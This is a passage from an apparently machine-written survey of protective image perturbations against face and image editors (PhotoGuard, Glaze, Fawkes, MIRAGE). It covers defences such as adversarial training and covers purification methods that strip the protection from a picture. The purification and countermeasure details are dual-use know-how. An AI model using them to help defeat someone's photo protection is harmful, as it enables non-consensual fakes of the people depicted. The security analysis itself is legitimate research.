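$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert G(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The diffusion attack pulls the finished edit towards a chosen image, which is closer to what the protector wants, but the gradient has to pass back through the denoising. That takes so much memory that the search runs only a few denoising steps. The encoder attack needs less computation and should transfer to any editor with the same encoder, while the diffusion attack is tied more closely to one model and one way of running it.

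*Pixel Is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) argues that latent diffusion models are vulnerable because of their encoder. With full access to the models, its attacks worked on latent diffusion models but failed on models that denoise pixels directly. If this is right, success against Stable Diffusion shows a weakness in its encoder and is little evidence that diffusion models in general are vulnerable. A manipulator could then avoid the protection by using a pixel-based editor.

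A protective perturbation can also target the description of the source face that guides every denoising step in a diffusion-based face swapper. This would explain the identity scores on DiffFace, where PGD reached 0.04, SCOL 0.41, NullSwap 0.56 and the latent attack 0.69. The latent attack scored highest, but compression at quality 70 reduces its score to 0.09. NullSwap keeps 99 per cent of its effect under processing, averaged over all the measures. Of the defences in the benchmark, it is the most promising for someone who fears a face swap and doesn't know which program will be used.

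### Editors in current use

Most of these experiments did not use the generators a manipulator would most likely choose today. Baek and colleagues selected models with public implementations, several of them from 2018 to 2022. Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022. Ruiz and colleagues named FaceApp as an example of an online editor, but tested their queries on StarGAN and GANimation. I2VShield, however, attacked recent open video models.

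None of these papers measures protection against a current commercial editor. The low transfer between openly available models is a reason for pessimism, because a company's encoder may be unlike any the protector can download. Protection is more likely to work if the product uses a public encoder or a standard face recogniser, but the protector usually cannot find out which components a product uses. She could test the product on her own protected portrait before posting it, but the test would cover only one edit by one version of the software, which the company could replace at any time after the portrait is public.

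## Defending a generative model against small input changes

A company that runs an image editor may want to make it less sensitive to small input changes for reasons unrelated to protected portraits. Users upload pictures that their phones have sharpened and their messaging apps have compressed, and two copies of the same photograph should produce the same edit. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so faces flicker if small differences between frames change the edit too much. Some owners also worry about sabotage. Ruiz and colleagues mention earlier work that used adversarial inputs to cause errors in networks that translate traffic scenes for self-driving cars. They also mention two methods for weakening the hidden signals that models like CycleGAN embed in their outputs.

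What a cautious owner wants is a generator for which

$$\lVert G(x+\eta,\,c) - G(x,\,c) \rVert \le K\,\lVert \eta \rVert$$

holds with a small K for every small change η. It makes no difference to the inequality who made the change or why. If it covers a saboteur's perturbation, it also covers the one a woman adds to her portrait before posting it, and the editor will turn her hair blond almost as if she had done nothing.

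How much a generator's stability against small input changes weakens protective perturbations depends on the kind of stability. Training only on pictures with random noise may not reduce the generator's sensitivity in the few directions where it is very sensitive, because random noise rarely lines up with them. Protection weakens more when the owner trains the generator against the worst possible small changes, or when routine processing, such as shrinking every upload to a standard size, erases fine patterns before they reach the generator.

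### Adversarial training for a GAN

The standard way to prepare for the worst case is adversarial training. For a classifier, Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\Big]$$

PGD handles the inner problem by finding a perturbation η that fools the current network. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters θ so that the network still outputs the correct label y. These two steps alternate throughout training.

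Ruiz and colleagues describe themselves as the first to adapt this to GANs. Their simpler version perturbs only the photograph that the generator receives:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\eta}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(x+\eta,\,c))\big)\big]$$

The generator G now has to produce edits that D accepts even when the input carries a perturbation.

The fuller version also perturbs what D receives:

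$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x+\eta')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(\tilde{y})\big)\big], \qquad \tilde{y} = G(x+\eta,\,c) + \eta''$$

As before, η alters the generator's input. The new perturbations are η′, which alters the real photograph before it reaches D, and η″, which alters the finished edit before D scores it. Small changes can fool D too, and when they do, the generator learns from misleading scores. In the simpler version, only the generated pictures start from perturbed inputs, so D could learn to recognise fakes by leftover traces of the perturbation. Perturbing the real photographs as well may prevent this.

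Ruiz and colleagues trained StarGAN in both ways for 50,000 iterations, using 10-step PGD with a budget of 0.1. Each perturbation takes ten extra passes through the networks, so this training takes several times the usual computation. They attacked the trained models with a budget of 0.05 on 250 edits, five for each of 50 portraits. They also tried slightly blurring the photograph before the edit, which needs no training. The attacks were white-box, meaning the protector knew the retrained generator and the exact blur.

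| Defence of StarGAN | Success, one FGSM step | Success, 10-step PGD | Mean squared error, PGD | Amplification, PGD (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.981 | 20 times |
| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 | 7.3 times |
| Training with a perturbed generator input | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 | 8.6 times |
| Training with perturbed inputs to both networks | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 | 7.4 times |
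| Generator-only version plus blur | 21.6% | 61.2% | 0.099 | 6.3 times |
| Full version plus blur | 10.4% | 37.2% | 0.062 | 5.0 times |

The last column shows the effect of the training better than the success rates, which make it look nearly useless. The full version reduced amplification from 20 times to about 7. Most edits still counted as disrupted because the success threshold, a mean squared error of 0.05, corresponds to an amplification of only √0.05/0.05, or about 4.5. Adding blur brought the average amplification close to that level, and the success rate dropped to 37.2 per cent. The average error was still above the threshold although nearly two thirds of the edits fell below it, so a minority must have been badly disrupted.

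Blur alone did about as well against PGD as the full version of the training. PGD still disrupted 89.2 per cent of edits with blur and 87.6 per cent with training, a difference of four edits out of 250, and the average error was slightly lower with blur. Training was clearly better only against the weak one-step attack. The PGD result is sobering because the training used perturbations twice as large as those in the test. Ruiz and colleagues call their method a first step, which seems fair.

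### What counts as a robust generator

The classifier formula depends on the label y, which stays fixed throughout training, so Guo and colleagues judge a classifier's defence by how much it lowers the attack success rate. A generator has no such label. Its own edit of the clean photograph, G(x, c), is the obvious replacement, but that edit changes during training.

A generative model can be stable against small input changes and still edit photographs badly. One that returned the same grey image for every photograph would be perfectly stable, and one that barely changed its input would also score well. A stability figure therefore means little without a measure of edit quality on unperturbed photographs, which Ruiz and colleagues don't report for their retrained StarGANs. Some of the fall in amplification could come from weaker or blurrier edits.

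A classifier can discard anything that doesn't affect the label, but a hair editor has to copy skin texture and background faithfully. If those parts of the photograph change by 5 levels, the same parts of the edit should change by 5 levels, so the right amplification there is about 1 rather than 0. Training therefore has to keep the model from exaggerating faint patterns while preserving its ability to reproduce small changes accurately.

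The two GAN losses above only partly express this goal, because they reward the edit of a perturbed photograph for looking real, not for matching the edit of the clean one. A realistic picture of a slightly different woman would still pass the discriminator. A loss could penalise the distance between G(x+η, c) and G(x, c) directly, but that penalty is smallest when the generator returns a bland image.

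Adversarial training is also less stable than ordinary GAN training, in which two networks compete and may never converge. It adds a search for the best perturbation, which changes whenever either network does, so the two networks and the search keep adjusting to one another.

Ohayon and colleagues' theorem predicts that any deterministic generator that reproduces the full variety of plausible results will lose image quality if it is made less sensitive to small input changes. The size of the loss seems to depend on the design. When Hotegni and colleagues penalised sensitivity, one of their face restorers lost little realism and another lost a lot. Neither result shows how much image quality a modern face editor would lose through adversarial training.

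### Guarantees instead of attacks

A measured success rate applies only to the attack used in the test. PGD can miss more effective perturbations, as it did on GANimation when the search stopped after 20 steps. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no perturbation within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage.

The inequality at the start of this section becomes a certificate if someone can prove a value for K. Suppose the input and output pictures have the same size. With a budget of 0.05, the root mean square change in the input is at most 0.05, so in the output it is at most 0.05K. Ruiz and colleagues' threshold is then out of reach whenever

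$$0.05\,K < \sqrt{0.05}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad K < 4.5$$

By this standard, a face editor with a proven K of 4 would withstand every protective perturbation of that strength, including ones nobody has invented yet.

It is difficult to prove that a deep network has such a small Lipschitz constant, because the product of the layers' bounds usually overestimates the true value. If each of twenty layers has a bound of 1.5, the product is more than 3,300. Spectral normalisation can lower the bounds, but it somewhat reduces the network's capacity.

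Randomised smoothing can show that a classifier is stable without analysing its layers. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. A clear enough majority proves that no small change to the picture could have altered the result. This doesn't carry over directly to a model that edits pictures, because its outputs can't be put to a vote. They can be averaged, but averaging many slightly different faces tends to blur them, which is the familiar trade-off between stability and sharpness.

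Even if a generator has a proven bound on pixel error, a protective perturbation might still spoil the likeness in a face swap, because a face can become unrecognizable when that error is very small.

### Purification

The manipulator often has no wish to retrain anything. He can process the picture before he edits it, and when the processing is meant to remove a perturbation, researchers call it purification. If T stands for the processing, the aim is

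$$G\big(T(x+\eta),\,c\big) \approx G(x,\,c)$$

T must keep what the generator needs from the photograph and remove what the protector added. This is possible in principle because photographs are very regular, and a crafted perturbation breaks some of those regularities in ways that a person overlooks but a program can measure.

In *MagDR*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) combined a detector of perturbed inputs with a reconstructor that tries to recover the normal edit. They tested it on CycleGAN for face replacement, StarGAN for attributes and GANimation for expressions. The detector's F1 score ranged from 0.92 to 1.00, compared with 0.40 to 0.89 for four detectors developed for attacks on classifiers and tested on the same tasks.

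Chen and colleagues think translation models are easier to defend than classifiers because attacks usually fill the output with meaningless patterns, which are easier to notice than a wrong label. This is a drawback for people protecting their portraits, since a badly distorted edit prevents a convincing fake but also lets the person making it see that the portrait carries a perturbation. Nullifying perturbations, designed to make the model return the input picture, were no stealthier in these tests. The detector still scored 0.97 or higher on those made for CycleGAN.

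The reconstruction results compare the recovered edit with the edit of the clean photograph. SSIM is a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The last column shows the published signal-to-noise ratios converted into levels out of 255.

| Measure taken against the perturbation | SSIM of the edit | Typical remaining difference (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| MagDR | 0.88 | 5 levels |
| Enlargement by a super-resolution network | 0.86 | 7 levels |
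| JPEG compression | 0.82 | 8 levels |
| Adversarial training plus blur | 0.69 | 10 levels |
| Random changes to the input (best of two methods) | 0.09 | 55 levels |

Ruiz and colleagues' success threshold is equivalent to about 29 levels, so all but the last of these measures brought the average edit well below it. MagDR did best, but ordinary compression did almost as well. Chen and colleagues appear not to have designed the perturbations to withstand any of these measures. That would explain why adversarial training plus blur looks much more effective here than in Ruiz and colleagues' own test, where the protector knew about both.

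Chen and colleagues tested MagDR's detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. As the attacker's search ran longer, the scores of competing detectors fell, while MagDR's stayed much steadier. They report no such test for the reconstructed edits, which matter more to the woman in the picture.

Protection against diffusion models has a similar weakness. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, observed that a latent diffusion model can reproduce a clean picture almost unchanged, while its reproduction of a protected picture visibly differs from the original. This happens because the perturbation, though invisible in the protected picture, causes the model's encoder to encode the picture incorrectly, and decoding makes the error visible.

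Cao and colleagues tested their purifier most thoroughly on Glaze. A classifier matched 90.8 per cent of generated pictures to the artist's style without protection, 42.5 per cent with protection, and 87.0 per cent after purification. For PhotoGuard, they edited the backgrounds of 80 photographs. The edits of protected photographs had an SSIM of 0.41 with the edits of clean ones. Purification raised this to 0.49, and plain JPEG compression raised it to 0.52.

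Those gains look small, but the example pictures show convincing edits after purification, so the score probably understates the recovery. A prompt such as "A person in an airplane" has many good results, and a well-made cabin interior can differ from the reference edit in almost every pixel.

Cao and colleagues then tried to make Glaze resist the purifier by adding a term to its loss that penalises the telltale difference between a picture and its reconstruction. The purifier still restored the style match from 40.8 to 81.9 per cent. With a much heavier penalty, the style match was already 77.1 per cent before purification, so most of the protection was gone. The new term conflicts with Glaze's method because Glaze works by making the encoder misrepresent the artwork, which the term penalises.

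This makes it doubtful that a small adjustment can fix this kind of protection, but it doesn't rule out a better design. The same team built both the purifier and the protector that failed against it, and tried only variants of one idea.

### How a protector can prepare

If the protector knows which processing step f the manipulator will apply, she can include it in her search:

$$\max_{\eta}\; L\big(G(f(x+\eta),\,c),\, r\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

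The gradient passes back through the generator and then through f, so PGD runs as before. Ruiz and colleagues used this method to attack the blurred StarGAN in the first table.

Blur shows why this works. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine patterns but mostly preserves coarse ones. The Gaussian blur that Ruiz and colleagues used (a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels) almost eliminates a stripe pattern that repeats every 2 pixels. It leaves about 6 per cent of the pattern's strength if the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, 50 per cent at 8 pixels and 84 per cent at 16. If the search for a perturbation doesn't account for the blur, it may use up the allowed change on patterns that never reach the generator. Including the blur in the search leaves almost no gradient from those patterns, so the search moves to coarser ones.

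She will rarely know the exact step. One answer is to average over K possibilities, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(G(f_k(x+\eta),\,c),\, r\big)$$

Every step of the search then needs K passes through the generator. Ruiz and colleagues' spread-spectrum method, named after a watermarking technique, uses only one f_k per step and cycles through the list, just as their iterative method cycles through instructions. This makes it about K times as fast. (Their printed formula applies the blur to the generator's output, but the text describes blurring before the edit, so f_k probably belongs inside G as written here.)

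In the grey-box test, a perturbation not designed to withstand blur lost most of its effect when the manipulator blurred the picture. The two versions designed for blur, spread-spectrum and averaging, kept working across several types and strengths of it. Spread-spectrum did better against strong Gaussian blur, while the averaging version had better mean results against box blur, which gives all neighbouring pixels equal weight.

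In *Anti-Forgery*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) convert the portrait to Lab colour, which describes each pixel by its lightness (L) and two colour values, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). Their search for a perturbation changes only a and b, then converts the picture back. It also switches the requested attribute from step to step. They argue that these changes look more natural and survive processing better than changes to the red, green and blue values.

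The table shows success rates on StarGAN with a budget of 0.05, except where noted. C&W is the optimisation attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

| Processing before the edit | PGD | C&W | Anti-Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 41.3% | 45.2% | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression, budget of 0.1 | 83.5% | 81.2% | 90.7% |
| Strong blur | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
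| Blur, with blur included in the search | 77.9% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Anti-Forgery ranks first in every row that involves processing. But the comparison with PGD is uneven, because PGD ran for 10 steps while Anti-Forgery and C&W ran for 500. Anti-Forgery's advantage over C&W is about 6 to 10 percentage points.

Preparing for blur mattered far more than changing the colour space. Including blur in the search raised PGD from 0 to 77.9 per cent, assuming the blur was about equally strong in the last two rows. Changing the colour space alone gained less than 6 points.

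JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so it is a little surprising that colour changes survive it. Perhaps the search converges on broad, smooth patches of colour, which coarse storage preserves. That would fit Wang and colleagues' description of their perturbations as continuous rather than sparse.

They also ran MagDR on perturbations of similar visible strength. The published errors convert to the following typical differences from the normal edit:

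| Perturbation | Before MagDR (calculated) | After MagDR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 64 levels | 9 levels |
| Anti-Forgery | 82 levels | 33 levels |

Wang and colleagues say that MagDR failed against their method. MagDR removed more than half of the damage, but the rest was still slightly above the 29 levels that count as success. It removed almost all of PGD's effect.

A program that detects adversarial noise still identified Anti-Forgery's perturbations fairly reliably. Its AUC, a score on which 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation, was 85 on StarGAN, compared with 90 for perturbations in ordinary colour values. Against a face swapper, Anti-Forgery succeeded on only 4.2 per cent of pictures before any processing, and neither of the two other methods exceeded 5.4 per cent, so surviving compression is of little use there.

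A social network's processing poses another problem because the protector can't write down f. The platform may resize, compress and re-encode the picture with settings it never publishes. *Image Privacy Protection* (2024), a survey, describes a method that learns a model of this compression and uses it in place of f to guide the search. Unlike the platform's real software, the learned model has a gradient. The survey doesn't name the method, but the description fits DF-RAP.

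This makes an unknown step known for as long as the platform keeps its settings. It also tailors the perturbation to that kind of processing, and blurring the picture may still defeat it.

### Testing against an opponent who knows the defence

In the Anti-Forgery table, blur stopped every PGD perturbation in one row and fewer than a quarter in the next. The rows differed in what the protector knew, so a defence's success against an unprepared opponent mostly reflects the opponent's lack of preparation. Research on classifiers ran into the same problem earlier. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors of adversarial examples.

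With protective perturbations, it also matters who moves last. Write L for the damage to the edit and let T range over everything the manipulator might do to the picture. Then

$$\max_{\eta}\min_{T}\; L\big(G(T(x+\eta)),\,G(x)\big) \;\le\; \min_{T}\max_{\eta}\; L\big(G(T(x+\eta)),\,G(x)\big)$$

On the left side of the inequality, the protector publishes first and the manipulator then chooses his processing. On the right, the manipulator commits to his processing first and the protector optimises against it. The inequality always holds because choosing second is never a disadvantage.

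In most white-box tests, the protector knows the defence, as with the blur in Ruiz and colleagues' table. These tests are suitable for checking a company's claim that its editor resists sabotage, but they are too optimistic for a woman deciding whether to rely on a perturbation. She needs to know what happens in real life, where the manipulator has studied her method and may use a purifier that didn't exist when she posted the picture.

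In Wang and colleagues' test of MagDR, neither side had adapted to the other. MagDR came out before Anti-Forgery, so its developers could not have prepared for colour perturbations, and Wang and colleagues did not include MagDR in their search. The remaining 33 levels show the result under these conditions. A purifier designed for colour perturbations might do better.

Researchers now more often test protections against manipulators who know about them. Zhang and colleagues classify 34 methods that protect pictures against already trained generators. By a count of their table, 18 were tested against a countermeasure aimed at the protection, nine only against routine processing such as compression, and seven against neither. All 18 date from 2025 or 2026. The original papers for the three older methods in the table, including PhotoGuard, did not test against such a countermeasure.

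The label "adaptive" in that table means only that researchers ran the test, not that the protection survived it. Targeted Ensemble Defense, one of the 18, weakened under purification. DORMANT, which protects photographs from programs that animate people, was tested against a manipulator who fine-tuned his model on protected pictures. Zhang and colleagues want future papers to report how much protection remains after such countermeasures and how visible the perturbation must be to achieve it.

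## Does protecting images before publication reduce harm?

People who protect their photographs want fewer harmful fakes in circulation. Most experiments measure something narrower, which is how much a perturbation changes the output of one generator. Getting from that to less harm takes five premises:

1. The manipulator edits the picture as the protector published it.
2. His generator resembles one she prepared for.
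3. Such generators stay vulnerable for as long as the picture is online.
4. A damaged output is useless to him.
5. The perturbation costs her little.

Protection stops a particular fake only if premises 1 to 4 are all true of that attempt. If each premise were true in 80 per cent of the attempts where the earlier ones were true, protection would stop about 41 per cent of attempts (0.8⁴). Premise 5 determines whether that is worth the effort.

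### Which picture, and which program

A manipulator often edits a different file from the one the protector posted. The platform may have compressed the image, or the manipulator may purify it to remove the perturbation or find an older copy without one. The protector can prepare for ordinary compression, and a casual manipulator will probably just save the picture and upload it to an editor, but the protector can do nothing about older, unperturbed copies.

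The choice of editing program is a bigger worry, since perturbations transfer poorly even between open models. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested protection against three commercial editors: GPT-Image-2, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image and Grok-Imagine-Image. They used PhotoGuard and two newer methods to compute perturbations on an open editor, Flux-Klein-4B. These perturbations spoiled Flux's edits but rarely stopped the commercial editors, which still produced high-quality pictures.

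MIRAGE itself takes another route. All three services screen uploaded pictures and refuse to edit those that appear to break their rules, so the method makes a harmless picture look forbidden:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le B}\; \sum_{i} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y \in T} \cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\, F_i(y)\big)$$

T is a set of images and captions of prohibited content, and each F_i is a public network that computes an embedding of an image or caption. The cosine measures similarity, as it does in NullSwap. With a budget B of 16 levels out of 255, each service refused more than 88 per cent of the pictures. The screening acts on the picture, so the protector doesn't need to guess the edit.

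In a smaller test on 48 pictures of people, compression and simulated screenshots made no difference. Cropping like that used in social media previews lowered GPT-Image's refusals to about 72 per cent. When the manipulator knew the method and had similar public networks, refusals by Gemini and Grok fell to 12.5 per cent, although an AI judge no longer identified the person in the treated picture as the same person.

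This is the best recent evidence that protection can work on services people use. However, the protection depends on the service's screening, which someone running an open model at home can leave out. Nasery and colleagues also warn that providers can change their screening without notice, so they reran their tests on 10 June 2026. The figures describe the services as they were that day.

### The protector moves first, and the manipulator can wait

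Suppose 𝒢ₜ contains every editing program available at time t, along with any processing a manipulator might apply first. The damage the protector can count on is

$$D(t) = \min_{G \in \mathcal{G}_t} L\big(G(x+\eta),\, G(x)\big)$$

If old programs remain available, 𝒢ₜ only grows, so D(t) can fall but never rise. One new program that resists η is enough to bring D(t) close to zero. Companies sometimes withdraw online models, but anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it. The protector can replace the picture on her own page, but not the copies that other people have saved.

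Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) developed this argument for the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. In their scenario, a company collects cloaked photographs from the web, trains a recogniser on them, and later tries to identify the same people in uncloaked photographs. Users have to choose a cloak before the company decides how to train its recogniser.

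Researchers tested cloaking on pictures of 530 celebrities, treating 20 of them in turn as a user who had cloaked every picture she posted. A standard recogniser misidentified unprotected people 8 per cent of the time and cloaked users 55 to 77 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained the recogniser on examples they had made with the public cloaking tools, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. Training against cloaks is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack keeps changing as the model does, because the cloaks on pictures already posted are fixed.

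A company may defeat the cloaks without knowing about them, because a later, better recogniser may happen to resist them. The dates in the face recognition tests support this less clearly than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against almost every recogniser they tried, including older ones. The second version, from April 2021, failed against MagFace, released a month earlier. Both look like ordinary failures to transfer. A separate experiment isolates the effect of time better. The researchers perturbed ordinary photographs to fool four leading image classifiers from 2015. The perturbations also fooled other classifiers of that period, but had almost no effect on much later ones.

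Switching to a better cloak didn't make up for pictures already published with an older one either. The second version of Fawkes completely defeated one recogniser when all of a user's pictures carried it. When half carried the old version and half the new, the recogniser's error rate was only 6 per cent.

### What happened to Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) reported that Fawkes gave at least 95 per cent protection in general and was completely successful against the commercial recognisers of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) recounts that in early 2021 the developers found evidence that Microsoft's Azure service had become resistant to the cloaks, and that they quickly changed the software.

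Microsoft may have done this unintentionally. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that many people have both cloaked and uncloaked pictures online, for example because a friend uploaded uncloaked ones. A recogniser that trains on both may learn to ignore the cloak.

UChicago CS, the Fawkes developers' own department, called the contest with Azure a "cat-and-mouse arms race". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject that comparison because a new version of Fawkes helps only with new pictures, whereas a better recogniser also works on all the old ones. The developers also seem to have stopped updating Fawkes. According to BGR, they last did so in May 2022, by which time people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times. It was still available in early 2026.

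Fawkes acts on training data and a protective perturbation acts on a finished generator, but in both cases the protector has to commit first. Once a protected portrait is published, the manipulator can run his generator on it at a time he chooses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that the advantage reverses when someone fools a finished recogniser, for instance by altering her appearance before she walks past a camera. In that case the recogniser's owner has already committed to a model, and she can adapt to it.

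Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that protection can carry over to each new generation of models because a decade of new designs has not removed neural networks' sensitivity to faint patterns. They may be right about the method, but an old perturbation can still fail against a new model. The CLIP-based recogniser that withstood LowKey was still vulnerable to perturbations made specifically for it. Someone posting a new portrait can use one of those, but the portraits they have already posted still carry the earlier kind.

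How long a cloak needs to last depends on when the harm would occur. A face recognition system can use an image of a face for many years, so a cloak that fails after two years only delays the problem. But two years is more than enough for a teenager who fears that classmates will fake a picture of her this term.

### Tests of the tools artists use

The best evidence based on human judgments of the results concerns artists. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, three tools meant to disrupt fine-tuning. Acting as forgers, they used widely available software to try to counter the protection on 18 works by one artist, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on those works. They did this for each of five historical and five contemporary artists, with ten prompts per artist.

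Paid annotators then compared pairs of generated pictures, one from the forger's model and one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. Five people judged each pair for style and, in a separate study, for quality. They should choose the forger's picture about half the time if protection had no lasting effect, and almost never if it worked very well.

With the most effective countermeasure, the median rate across artists was above 40 per cent for each of the three tools, so some protection remained, but not much. The paper's stronger claim, that the results were indistinguishable, relies mainly on letting the forger pick the best of four countermeasures for each picture while allowing the comparison model only one attempt. This favours the forger, though a real forger could do the same.

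Perhaps more worrying, annotators preferred the forger's pictures 30 per cent of the time even when he did nothing to counter Glaze. Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10 per cent. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can neither see nor control.

The annotators were not artists. Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in protective tools. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers are potential customers, so their opinion matters to an artist's income. Protection also varied widely between artists, and the tools gave them no way to check their own risk.

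A second group's paper, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about other protections. It presents a system that recognises protected artworks and removes the protection. The University of Cambridge reports that the system detected Nightshade-protected images with 99.98 per cent accuracy. Public availability weakens these tools, because opponents can download them and produce as many protected examples as they want. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, told Research in Germany (*Light in the darkness*, 2025) that the team wants to work with artists and other researchers on stronger tools.

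### The Glaze team's answer

The Glaze Project confirmed that Hönig and colleagues' countermeasure substantially weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0, and it released version 2.1 in response. It also argued that the countermeasure often destroys part of the artwork along with the protection, especially in faces and heavily textured styles. After testing the researchers' code, the project acknowledged that it produced better images than its own first attempt to reproduce the countermeasure.

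The larger disagreement is about whether imperfect protection is worth offering. The Glaze Project compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It says artists understand that they will have to update the software and treat their pictures again.

Updating Glaze is only partly like updating a virus scanner. An updated scanner also checks the old files on a computer, but, as Hönig and colleagues point out about version 2.1, an updated Glaze can't change a picture already on a forger's disk. Treating a picture again does help against anyone who first downloads it after the change. It also helps that artists keep producing new work, whereas old portraits of a person are still useful for making fakes of her.

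The two sides disagree less about permanence than their exchange suggests. The Glaze Project tells users that Glaze is not a permanent solution, citing Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and presents it as a way to protect artists while law and regulation catch up. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also look to legislation, but they don't think the technical stopgap works. Even a short delay could be worthwhile for an artist who would otherwise lose commissions this year.

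### What a failed edit is worth

Even if the perturbation works and spoils a stranger's first attempt at a fake, he can try again with another program or another photograph. A crude fake may also be enough if he wants to humiliate someone.

A manipulator using a diffusion editor can also rerun the same edit from different starting noise and hope for a better result. Tests may understate this risk. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, the paper that introduced PhotoGuard, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) first looked for starting noise that gave a realistic edit of the clean picture, then used the same noise on the protected one. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but a manipulator would try many starting points on the protected picture and keep the best result.

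People could already fake pictures in Photoshop, but generators reduced the skill and time it takes. Salman and colleagues designed PhotoGuard to bring back some of that effort, in the hope that many people will give up. They don't claim that it makes malicious editing impossible.

The extra effort of getting past the protection might deter someone acting on a whim. It is less likely to once somebody has built a countermeasure into a free program, because getting past the protection may then take only one click. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) warns that general-purpose image models already threaten these protections and will keep improving.

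Deterring most people may also reduce harm less than it appears to. If ten people each try to fake a picture of the same woman, and protection makes each of them give up with probability 0.8, the average number of fakes falls from ten to two. But if they decide independently, the chance that at least one persists is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Protection therefore helps her a lot if every fake does separate damage, but little if one fake that spreads through her workplace does nearly all the damage.

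### Twenty photographs

Few people have only one photograph online. Suppose a woman posts 20 and each stays protected with probability 0.9. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all 20 stay protected is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If someone publishes 20 protected images and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying protected, two will fail on average. For a 90 per cent chance that all 20 stay protected, each image would need a probability of about 99.5 per cent, assuming failures are independent.

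One photograph whose protection fails may be enough for a manipulator who needs a single usable picture of someone's face. This matters less to a person worried about one particular photograph, because edits of that photograph can still fail after another has lost its protection.

Independence is a doubtful assumption. She probably protects all the pictures with the same tool, and the manipulator probably runs them through the same program, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that 80 per cent of manipulators use a program she prepared for, against which each picture holds with probability 0.99. The rest use an unfamiliar one, against which the probability is 0.54. The average for a single picture is still 0.9, but the chance that all 20 hold is now

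$$0.8 \times 0.99^{20} + 0.2 \times 0.54^{20} \approx 0.65$$

This is much better than 12 per cent. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from the unfamiliar program, even though only a fifth of manipulators use it. A determined manipulator can choose both that program and the picture, so her chance of keeping all 20 pictures safe from him is practically zero. The average success rate is therefore a poor measure of her protection against him.

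The calculation also leaves out pictures she didn't protect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photograph online could defeat the face cloaks they tested. Many face swappers also need only one unprotected picture. VentureBeat notes a similar limit for Glaze, which can't help with artworks that others have already scraped.

### What protection costs the owner

Protecting an image can visibly alter it. The Glaze Project says that its changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and MIRAGE leaves noticeable marks at larger perturbation budgets. Protection can also be inconvenient, since Fawkes has no mobile version and users have to move each photograph to a computer before posting it. Glaze's developers found that many artists worked on phones or tablets and few had powerful graphics processors, so they set up a free web service that does the computing.

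Nasery and colleagues found that MIRAGE works best when it makes software classify an image as sexually explicit, because services screen such content most strictly. A protected family photograph could therefore look explicit to other software too, and a social network that screens uploads might remove it or flag the account.

False confidence could be the largest cost. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about careful people who would have kept their pictures offline, but post them because they trust the tool. Suppose someone would post n pictures without protection and m with it, and protection prevents a fraction p of the misuse each picture would otherwise attract. Expected misuse falls only if

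$$m(1-p) < n$$

If protection stops half of all misuse, she can post almost twice as many pictures without being worse off. If it stops only a tenth, posting 12 per cent more leaves her worse off. This calculation leaves out the benefits of posting, such as sharing photographs or showing work to customers.

Nobody can yet reliably estimate p. People had downloaded Glaze 2.3 million times by March 2024, which shows that they want protection but not that it works. Zhang and colleagues find that evidence on all kinds of protective perturbations is still scarce outside controlled benchmarks. A useful study would have to follow people who protect their pictures and a comparable group who don't, and count the fakes that appear of each group.

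### Help from the developers

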